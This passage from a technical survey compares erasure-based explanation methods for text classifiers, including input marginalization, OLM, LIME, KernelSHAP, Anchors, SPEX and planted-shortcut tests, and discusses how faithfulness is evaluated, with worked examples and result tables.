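The scores also depend on BERT, which supplies the substitutes. In one comparison, "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631, although neither word expresses an opinion. After further training BERT on film reviews, Kim and colleagues obtained 0.007 and 0.321, which they regard as more reasonable. The classifier was the same both times, so the change came entirely from BERT.

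The main test replaced the highest-scoring words one after another, up to 20% of the tokens, and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. A smaller area under the confidence curve (AUCrep) means a faster fall and, by this measure, a better explanation. Over 700 sentences, input marginalization scored 0.4972, the unknown-word symbol 0.5170 and zero erasure 0.5284. But BERT supplied the replacement words for both input marginalization and the test used to evaluate it.

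Pham and colleagues examined whether this favoured input marginalization. They added plain deletion to the comparison and ran the test in two versions:

| Source of the scores | Test replaces words using BERT | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.4922 | 0.4732 |
| Padding | 0.4970 | 0.4374 |
| Unknown-word symbol | 0.5047 | 0.4464 |
| Deletion | 0.5065 | 0.4241 |

Lower is better in both columns. Input marginalization ranked first when the test replaced words using BERT and last when the test deleted them, and the reverse was true of deletion. On four other measures that avoid this bias toward the method that matches the test, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

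Other methods choose substitutes more simply. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent, a method for generative models that replaces each context token with plausible alternatives and measures how much the probability of the next token changes. Basu and Chakraborty fill gaps with tokens from other texts, after filtering out those that would indicate the label. This is meant to preserve the text's length, but it breaks the grammar. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

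### OLM and the case for likely inputs

Also in 2020, Harbecke and Alt proposed nearly the same method under the name OLM, which combines occlusion with a language model. It takes a difference in probability instead of log-odds:

score(i) = f(x) − Σ p(w | rest of x) × f(x with w at position i)

They estimate the sum by drawing 100 words from BERT for each position.

Harbecke and Alt argue that an explanation method should query a model only with inputs that could plausibly occur. A classifier's output on "It's a ." may not be relevant to how it handles real reviews. This argument is convincing for explaining decisions about well-formed text, but less convincing for a model whose users send fragments and typing errors, because it regularly receives broken input. Harbecke and Alt also admit that a language model can produce sentences that are ungrammatical, or grammatical but senseless for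 the task.

They consider it better to derive an explanation method from theory than from experiments, and they prove that OLM satisfies four axioms:

- Implementation Invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: if one network is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Sensitivity-1: a word's score equals the change in the prediction when the method occludes the word.
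- Class Zero-Sum: a word's scores add up to zero over all the labels.

OLM does not satisfy Completeness, which requires the words' scores to add up to the prediction. No method can satisfy both Completeness and Class Zero-Sum. The scores of every word for every label would have to add up to 1 under Completeness, because the label probabilities add up to 1, but to 0 under Class Zero-Sum. Harbecke and Alt accept this because they doubt that scores with a fixed total can represent how words interact.

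Deletion scored by a difference in probability satisfies the same four axioms as OLM, though, so the axioms are no reason to prefer OLM over deletion. Input marginalization violates Linearity and, with three or more labels, Class Zero-Sum as well, because log-odds don't add up the way probabilities do.

On real sentences, the two operators can give very different scores. A sentiment classifier correctly labelled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." as negative, and of the methods that Harbecke and Alt compared, only theirs gave "forced" a high score. When BERT's replacement was "warm" or "wonderful", the probability of "negative" fell below 0.001, while with "cold" or "old" it stayed at about 1. Deleting "forced" had little effect, probably because "condescending" was still there. The high score shows that a different word in that position could have reversed the label, not that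 the label depended on the presence of "forced".

Across the test sentences, the average correlation between OLM's scores and deletion scores was 0.52 for sentiment, 0.60 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation on grammaticality would be expected if the broken grammar left by deletion affects that classifier most. But it shows only that the two methods differ, and Harbecke and Alt point out that there was no general way to evaluate explanations.

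### Predictable words

Input marginalization and OLM both include the original word in the average, and this has an unwelcome consequence. Let q be the original word's likelihood and m the classifier's average output with all the other candidates. Then OLM's score is

f(x) − [q × f(x) + (1 − q) × m] = (1 − q) × (f(x) − m)

The term f(x) − m is the difference between the model's output with this word and its output with likely alternatives. The score multiplies this difference by 1 − q, so it shrinks as the word becomes more predictable.

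Suppose a classifier gives "The film was a waste of time" a probability of 0.97 for "negative". When "waste" is masked, the language model predicts it with a likelihood of 0.96. The other candidates are "matter" (likelihood 0.03, probability of "negative" 0.40) and "lot" (0.01 and 0.30), so m, their average probability weighted by likelihood, is 0.375. Replacing "waste" with these alternatives lowers the probability by 0.595 on average, but their combined likelihood is only 0.04, so the word's score is 0.04 × 0.595, or about 0.02. If deleting "waste" lowers the probability to 0.45, its leave-one-out score is 0.52.

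Pham and colleagues raised this objection and found that such words are common. BERT gave a likelihood of 0.979 to "stepping" in "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", and 0.9997 to "hot" in "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". Across three datasets, BERT's first guess was the original word 49%, 59% and 65% of the time, with an average likelihood of at least 0.81 in those cases. When the likelihood is 0.81, a difference in probability can't exceed 0.19, however much the classifier relies on the word.

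They also replaced the classifier's final layer with random values, which should change an explanation of the classifier considerably. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero in all three random versions. In the sentiment task, 62% of scores from input marginalization changed sign, compared with 71% for deletion.

The limit of 0.19 applies to probabilities. Kim and colleagues' method uses log-odds, which can still be large when a classifier is almost certain. In log-odds, the predictable word "waste" scores 5.30 with deletion and 0.88 with input marginalization, so it loses most of its score but doesn't end up near zero.

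The small score could be defended as correct, since Harbecke and Alt interpret a score as the value of the information a word adds, and "hot" adds almost nothing to "air balloons". But although BERT can infer "hot" from its neighbours, the classifier may be unable to and may depend on the word itself. Substitution measures the effect of having this word rather than other likely words, which is reasonable to want to know but is a different question from whether the classifier used the word.

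Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the factor 1 − q. But Pham and colleagues point out that when a word is highly predictable, the other candidates have almost no likelihood, so using them would bring back the unnatural text that substitution was meant to avoid.

### Fluent text from a language model

Realistic substitutes are more useful when many words are missing. LIME, a widely used method, deletes random sets of words and fits a weighted sum, with one weight per word, to the classifier's outputs. On average, it removes about half the text. Pham and colleagues found that these deletions lowered the classifier's accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When they had BERT fill the gaps, LIME's explanations became slightly but consistently better on tests that retrain the classifier without the words an explanation ranks highest.

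*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to replace the hidden words. For each choice of words to hide, the model writes one filling and must leave all the other words unchanged. Half of the 20 fillings are meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to change it. The scores then come from a weighted sum fitted to the classifier's outputs, as in LIME.

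The test used 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, and compared the method's scores with words that people had marked as important. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get about 0.5. The other methods tested included LLiMe, in which a language model paraphrases the text freely, and Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the classifier's internals.

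| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest figure in every column. LIME gets only 0.255 on the grammar task, where Mihaila and colleagues write that broken sentences provide no signal. But scores without any signal would get about 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 for grammar and 0.664 for toxic language, both higher than LIME-LLM's figures. LIME's scores therefore did contain information about the marked words, and the table can't show that fluent text explains LIME-LLM's higher figures.

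Agreement with human judgement also tests plausibility, not faithfulness, and the method's design favours agreement. When the filling should change the label, the procedure tends to hide words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and doesn't allow synonyms as replacements. A change of label then counts as evidence for words the procedure had already selected.

The figures also depend on which language model writes the fillings. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the sentiment figure fell from 0.681 to 0.578 and the toxic language figure fell from 0.627 to 0.550, with the same classifiers and texts.

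## Removing several words at once

Leave-one-out can miss words that duplicate each other, such as "awful" and "dreadful" in the same review. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for "negative" if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0.

The remedy is to remove words in combination. A coalition is the subset of words left in the text, and v(S) is the model's output on coalition S. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players, turn these outputs into one score per word. Starting with neither "awful" nor "dreadful" in the text, we add them one at a time and record how much each changes the output. Whichever word comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its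 Shapley value is the average, (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2.

Suppose a classifier returns 1 only if "not" and "good" are both present. The first word added contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each again gets 1/2. Leave-one-out gives each word 1, because removing either one drops the output to 0.

| Rule | Output with neither, one, both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
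|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Both words are needed | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |

Shapley values repair the misleading zeros, but they are identical for two opposite rules. The interaction in the last column tells the rules apart:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

A negative interaction means that the words duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they work together.

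Real classifiers are less tidy, but a Shapley value near zero can still hide a large effect. In the invented example "The film was not good", the probability of "negative" is 0.92, and it falls to 0.15 without "not". If it is 0.60 without "good" and 0.50 without either word, the Shapley value of "not" is (0.10 + 0.77) / 2, or about 0.44. "Good" lowers the probability by 0.35 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.32 when "not" is present, so its Shapley value is about −0.02. The interaction between the two words, which is 0.67, reveals the effect.

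### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which scores the words of a text as follows:

1. List the distinct words of the text. Each can be present or absent, and removing a word removes all its occurrences.
2. Pick at random how many words to keep, then pick that many words at random. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Run the model on each resulting text.
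4. Give each text a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the words present, with errors on heavily weighted texts counting for more. Limit it to a few words, and use their coefficients as the scores.

For text, D is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two lists of words. With 20 distinct words and σ = 0.25, a text missing one word has a weight of 0.99, a text missing half of them has a weight of 0.25, and a text with only one word left has a weight close to 0.

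Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism". Explaining a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples, but a large language model takes much more compute to run.

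A linear model can't represent an "either word" rule exactly, so LIME's scores depend on how it weights the sampled texts. If all four coalitions of "awful" and "dreadful" count equally, each word gets 1/2. As σ shrinks, texts missing both words lose nearly all their weight and the scores approach 0, as in leave-one-out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the original text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled outputs and showing the user the result.

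### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

For a text of M words, the Shapley value of word i is

score(i) = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that lacks word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that these are the only additive scores with three properties:

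- Local accuracy: the scores, plus the output with every word removed, add up to the model's output on the full text.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input scores 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its score doesn't fall.

Leave-one-out fails the first test because its scores add up to 0 under the "either" rule and 2 under the "both" rule. Shapley values computed from probabilities also satisfy Harbecke and Alt's Class Zero-Sum, because they divide up only the difference in probability between the full text and the empty one, and these differences add up to 0 across the labels.

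However, the proof of uniqueness assumes that v has already been chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that v is often the most consequential choice in methods of this kind. Lundberg and Lee define v as the average prediction over inputs that share the remaining features. To make this practical, they can assume that features are independent, but words are not. Deleting words or replacing them with a mask symbol defines a different v and so produces different Shapley values.

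Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share out credit in the same way. They described a sickness score that is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley value of each is 1. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with other methods' scores. This supports Shapley values as a way to divide credit when everyone knows the scoring rule, but it doesn't test whether they describe a neural network correctly.

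Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating the scores, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces the weights. A coalition that keeps k of M words gets

weight = (M − 1) / [(M choose k) × k × (M − k)]

where "M choose k" is the number of coalitions of that size. For a five-word sentence, the weights are:

| Words kept | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Combined weight |
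|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 | 5 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The infinite weights mean the linear model must match the output exactly for the empty text and the full text. The scores for "awful" and "dreadful" must therefore add up to 1. Each word alone produces an output of 1, so the closest fit gives each word a score of 1/2.

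LIME gives a text steadily less weight as more words are removed, but KernelSHAP gives a text with one word left as much weight as a text with one word missing. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice between these weightings significantly changes how an explanation divides non-linear effects among features.

An exact calculation for M words needs 2^M runs of the model, which is 32 for five words but 1,048,576 for 20. KernelSHAP therefore usually works from a sample of coalitions, and different samples can produce different rankings of the words. Leave-one-out needs only 21 runs for 20 words and no sampling.

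### Anchors

The Anchors method looks for a few words that are enough to keep a prediction the same when the other words change. An early version, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fixes some words, replaces the others with sampled ones, and measures how often the prediction stays the same. The fixed words form a rule, and this share is its precision. The search adds whichever word gives the highest precision, one at a time, until precision reaches a threshold such as 95%. In one example, a model that answers questions about images answered "banana" for one image about 95% of the time as long as the question kept the word "What". Later versions also consider coverage, the share of inputs to which a rule applies. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), a rule of four words from a restaurant review has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.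 *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) reports a user study in which such rules helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than linear explanations did. But like the smallest sufficient inputs that De Cao and colleagues studied, a short rule can omit words that matter, for example by including only one of "awful" and "dreadful".

### Testing the methods on single-pass decision models

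A new type of model makes large samples of coalitions more practical. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which takes a text and a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer in a single pass, without generating text. Within weeks, other companies released similar models with open weights. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited five of them, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, all built on the language model Qwen3.5.

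These models suit erasure because they return probabilities directly, and Delaunay found that identical requests produced identical numbers. They also return a "confidence" value, but this measures how concentrated the probabilities are, so an explanation should track the probability instead. For example, probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 give a confidence of 0.632. Asking two questions in one request can change the answers. It reversed 11.7% of the smallest model's yes-or-no answers over 900 texts, so Delaunay asked each question separately when computing explanations.

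Delaunay reports that 512 coalitions take 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast models, about 15 seconds on an ordinary language model limited to one output token, and 4 to 41 minutes if that model generates a longer answer. The shortest times include parallel requests and reuse of stored results, while the 41 minutes is the 4.9 seconds for one request multiplied by 512. The shortest times are also hard to reconcile with the fastest model's reported peak of 40 requests per second, at which 512 coalitions would take about 13 seconds. That would still be much faster than generating longer answers.

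To compare explanation methods, Delaunay planted rules with known trigger words in questions about routine medical notes, which the models would normally rate as non-urgent. One such rule was to answer "immediate" if the note contained "velvet" or "cobalt". The 86 cases covered several kinds of rule, and Delaunay scored the explanations only where the model had followed the rule. The table gives the share of the k top-ranked words that were triggers, where k is the number of triggers.

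| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, probability | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words | 71.4% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 64.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.1% |

Leave-one-out fails where the two-word example suggests it would, but not completely, because removing one trigger can still lower the probability slightly. LIME probably does worst with three triggers because their effect shows only in texts with all three removed, and LIME gives those texts less weight. It found 57.1% of the triggers in that case, not far above the 40.5% found by random rankings.

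Each row covers only 22 to 28 evaluations. By Delaunay's figures, the four models in this comparison followed the planted rules about 529 times, but the results cover 148 evaluations across all the rules. The reason for the difference is unclear.

### When probabilities hide redundancy

KernelSHAP found the triggers on both the probability and log-odds scales, but the choice of scale matters more for identifying how the triggers combine. In Delaunay's example of a medical note with two warning signs, removing one lowers the log-odds (using natural logarithms) from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. If removing the second sign lowered the log-odds by another 1.7, the probability would fall to 0.750, a drop about four times as large.

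Delaunay therefore calculated interactions on both scales. The procedure takes a text's highest-ranked words, runs the model on every coalition of them (at most 64), and averages each pair's interaction over the coalitions of the other words. It counts as recovering a rule if it identifies the right pairs of trigger words and gives their interaction the right sign.

| Rule | Recovered from probabilities | Recovered from log-odds |
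|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 92.0% |

Log-odds are better for the "either" rules, where probabilities are close to 1. They are slightly worse for the "both" rule, because the probability is close to 0 when a trigger is missing, and log-odds magnify tiny changes there. Removing two words at a time from the full text recovered only 3.6% of the three-word rules on either scale, since the third trigger was still there.

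An interaction can also appear on one scale but not the other. If each warning sign contributes 1.7 to the log-odds regardless of the other, their interaction is zero in log-odds but about −0.15 in probability, so whether the signs count as redundant depends on the scale.

On ordinary texts, the advantage of coalitions is smaller and less consistent. Delaunay removed the top-ranked words from 100 texts and measured the average fall in probability. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the fall was 0.591 with leave-one-out's ranking and 0.658 to 0.664 with the three coalition methods. But leave-one-out was better at finding the sentences that determined a patient's urgency. About 55% of its top words came from those sentences, compared with 48% to 52% for the other methods and 33% for a random ranking. It was also better at finding command words in attempts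 to hijack a chatbot, scoring 32.8%, while KernelSHAP scored 22.8% in log-odds and 8.7% in probability.

Sampling error may account for part of this. On ten texts, KernelSHAP's rankings from 512 coalitions correlated at only 0.81 to 0.86 with its rankings from 1,024.

Delaunay also compared deleting words with replacing them with the text "[MASK]". On the sentence task, replacement reduced the fall in probability from 0.664 to 0.598 for KernelSHAP's log-odds ranking but increased it from 0.195 to 0.297 for a random ranking, so the gap between the two rankings shrank by about a third. Delaunay's explanation is that the symbol was absent from the models' pretraining data. The results fit this explanation, since inserting the symbol lowers the probability even when the missing words hardly matter.

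### Finding interactions in long texts

Checking every possible interaction quickly becomes impossible. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that earlier methods for measuring interactions stop at around 20 inputs, while theirs handles about 1,000. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, but SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

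SPEX is computationally feasible because it assumes that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions have much effect and each involves only a few words. It chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. It can then use the changes in the model's output to identify the groups of words that interact, without testing each group separately. Kang and colleagues say that the method can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

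The SPEX paper examines why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer to an altered trolley problem 92.1% of the time. In the altered problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

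SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this roughly tenfold by also assuming that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same words. They tested this assumption on 20 examples from sentiment classification and image captioning. When they dropped one member from each of the strongest interactions, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time on average. ProxySPEX trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It uses decision trees because they learn nested patterns easily.

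A perfect double negative would violate the second assumption. Suppose the sentence about acting is positive with both "never" and "fails" or with neither, and negative with only one. Each word then reverses the effect of the other, so the pair has a strong interaction but each word has an average effect of zero. A method that finds pairs through the effects of their individual words might miss this one. The 80% figure suggests such cases are uncommon among the strongest interactions, but 20 examples can't show how often they occur in other tasks.

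Even with the saving, long texts are expensive. For a review of 256 words, Butler and colleagues' experimental settings require 4,096 to 16,384 runs.

### The cost of removing more text

Removing larger groups of words can reveal redundancy, but it also makes the inputs stranger. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example "This a really movie with music and intricate", left over from a sentence praising a film. ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge such fragments, so they told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. This instruction made the procedure work, but it also changed the prompt whose effect they were studying.

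SPEX and ProxySPEX have a related problem because both measure faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on randomly masked texts. If a mask keeps each of 256 words with a probability of one half, nearly every test text lacks between 41% and 59% of its words. A high score therefore mostly shows that the explanation describes the model's behaviour on reviews with about half their words missing.

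One of Delaunay's medical notes suggests how this can affect a score. The patient has been having a seizure for more than five minutes, and the note opens by saying that she has come to the emergency department. Removing "emergency" from the full note lowers the probability of "immediate" by only 0.03, but KernelSHAP gives the word a score of 0.22, close to the 0.27 for "seizing". When most of the note is missing, "emergency" may be the strongest remaining sign of urgency, so its high score may come mainly from fragments unlike anything a doctor would write.

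## How erasure is used to test faithfulness

Leave-one-out and KernelSHAP gave conflicting scores to the word "emergency" in Delaunay's medical note. Both scores follow correctly from their definitions, so checking the arithmetic can't show which one better describes what the model relied on. Researchers have mostly tried to settle such disagreements with more erasure, removing the words that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes.

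### Why nobody can check faithfulness directly

Faithfulness is about a model's reasoning process, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers have no standard way to define that process or to compare two such processes. Anyone with full access to a neural network can read every number inside it, but those numbers don't directly show which words served as reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They also reject tests that use the correct labels of the texts, because people need faithful explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones.

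That leaves indirect tests. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing ones depend on three assumptions:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method fails if it explains two such models differently.
- The prediction assumption: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.
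- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Removing the highest-ranked parts should then change the decision, and removing the lowest-ranked parts should not.

All three assumptions can be false. Two programs could always agree on whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s, even though one counts both digits and the other keeps a running difference. Leave-one-out automatically passes any test based on the first assumption, because it uses only inputs and outputs and so gives the same scores to any two models that respond identically to every text. Erasure tests depend on the third assumption, which "not good" violates.

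### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each answer, and proposed two erasure measures to go with them. If r is the set of words that an explanation ranks highest in a text x, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

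where f is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text. Suppose that probability is 0.90. It falls to 0.30 when we remove the top words, and it is 0.85 when we keep only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so the second name is easy to misread.

The two measures can disagree. If either "awful" or "dreadful" is enough for a prediction, an explanation that selects only "awful" has a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because "dreadful" still supports the prediction. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that the explanation selected irrelevant words or that it selected only one of several good reasons.

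Both measures also depend on how many words r contains. DeYoung and colleagues either set the number to the average length of the passages that people marked in each dataset, or avoided choosing by using a deletion curve. For the curve, they removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. In the invented example, the curve might look like this:

| Share of tokens removed | Probability | Fall from 0.90 |
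|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The average fall is 0.36. The paper's formula also includes a step 0 and divides by six, which gives 0.30 if that step removes nothing.

Such a figure means little by itself, since removing half of a text usually does some damage whichever words are removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also scored random rankings. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, slightly better than the 0.081 for random rankings. But their sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random rankings.

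The results also showed that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. On articles about clinical trials, attention weights matched human-marked passages far better than gradients did (0.506 against 0.016, where 1 is a perfect match). Yet removing the words with the most attention left the model's confidence almost unchanged, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002. Removing the words ranked highest by gradients gave 0.046, which is still small.

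### Erasure tests of attention

Many researchers had been using attention weights as explanations because the model already computes them to make its prediction and they add up to 1. An attention layer uses these weights to combine a list of vectors, one per word or sentence, into a single vector. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights rank those vectors by their effect on the decision. They did not examine how the vectors relate to the original words.

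To erase a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights to keep their sum at 1. Without this rescaling, the combined vector would shrink to a size that never occurred in training. They ran the test on classifiers for question topics and for film, product and business reviews.

Serrano and Smith compared erasing the highest attention weight with erasing a random one in a type of network that applied attention to whole sentences. In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, erasing the highest weight changed the decision but erasing the random one did not. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither changed it. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over a document, so that several sentences could each support the same label.

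They then erased vectors from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. For comparison with attention, they also ranked the vectors by gradient, meaning how fast the output would change with each attention weight. They compared the two rankings on 16 models that blend each word's vector with its context before applying attention. In ten, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more.

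This design doesn't require a list of the important words. Finding a smaller set that changes the decision is enough to prove that ranking by attention did not produce the smallest one. It doesn't prove that gradients are faithful, and Serrano and Smith don't claim that it does. The gradient ranking also had an advantage, because it measures sensitivity to the same weights that the test sets to zero.

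In models that did not mix in context from surrounding words, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. So the problem may lie partly in the earlier layers, which can spread information from one informative word over many positions. Serrano and Smith caution that other forms of attention, including the kind in transformers, could behave differently.

### Comparing methods across tasks

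Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of explanation in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They tested a convolutional network, an LSTM and the transformer BERT on three datasets, which were tweets of about 20 tokens, film reviews of about 835 tokens, and e-SNLI. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest, and recorded the model's performance at each step. They then calculated the area under the resulting curve for each method and compared it with the area for random scores.

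This was one of five properties they measured. The others were agreement with words that people had marked, how well the scores predict the model's confidence, and two kinds of consistency. For example, if two copies of a network trained from different random starting points have similar internal activity on a text, their explanations should be similar too. Gradient methods did best overall across the tasks and networks.

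That verdict rests partly on agreement with people, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The masking test also uses correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. If a model already misclassifies a text, masking words can't make its answer any more wrong, so the test is of little use for judging explanations of errors.

DeYoung and colleagues had reached a different result with a similar test. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of their seven datasets, ahead of gradients and attention. The two studies used different models, removed words differently and summarized their results differently, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

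### The circularity objection

LIME's success in ERASER has another possible explanation, since LIME gets its scores by removing words and ERASER judges them by removing words.

If an explanation may pick only one word, i, and the test deletes it, comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x without i), which is exactly the leave-one-out score. No method can therefore beat leave-one-out on this test, whatever the model does internally. With larger sets of words, the best-scoring method would be to try every set and keep the one with the largest fall, and Hase and colleagues later searched for high-scoring sets directly. Pham and colleagues' comparison of deletion and input marginalization had the same problem of overlap between method and test.

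Someone who defines importance as the effect of removal can accept all this. By that definition, leave-one-out is right and the test confirms that the program works. The objection applies when researchers use erasure tests to conclude that gradients or attention weights are less faithful than an erasure method, because the test assumes the erasure method's definition of importance. A test that changed word vectors by tiny amounts would favour gradients in the same way.

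### Planting evidence in the training data

One reply is to build models whose reasons are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with shortcuts, simple rules that a model picks up from its training data but that fail elsewhere. For example, other researchers had found that BERT largely ignores the text of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Their procedure has five steps:

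1. Invent tokens that do not occur in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1", and a rule that connects them to the labels.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. These copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new texts that contain the tokens. The first should be right almost every time and the second should do no better than chance.
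5. Explain the first model's predictions and count how many of the planted tokens are at the top of the ranking.

The fourth step makes the answer known. If the model with the shortcut succeeds and the model without it is guessing, nothing in the texts except the shortcut can account for the difference. Across nine combinations of datasets and rules, the models with shortcuts were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, and those without were 50% accurate.

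In the simplest rule, one token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined it. For the last two rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a token by itself didn't predict the label.

The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens, averaged over the nine combinations. The test uses the top word for the one-token rule and the top two words for the others.

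| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word vector | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| LIME with 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. LIME, the only erasure method here, was always close to the best method on both models, so its good results in ERASER were probably not due to circularity alone. Small choices in the arithmetic also affected the results. A gradient contains one number for each dimension of the word vector, and averaging these numbers instead of taking the length of the vector they form lowered the figures for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

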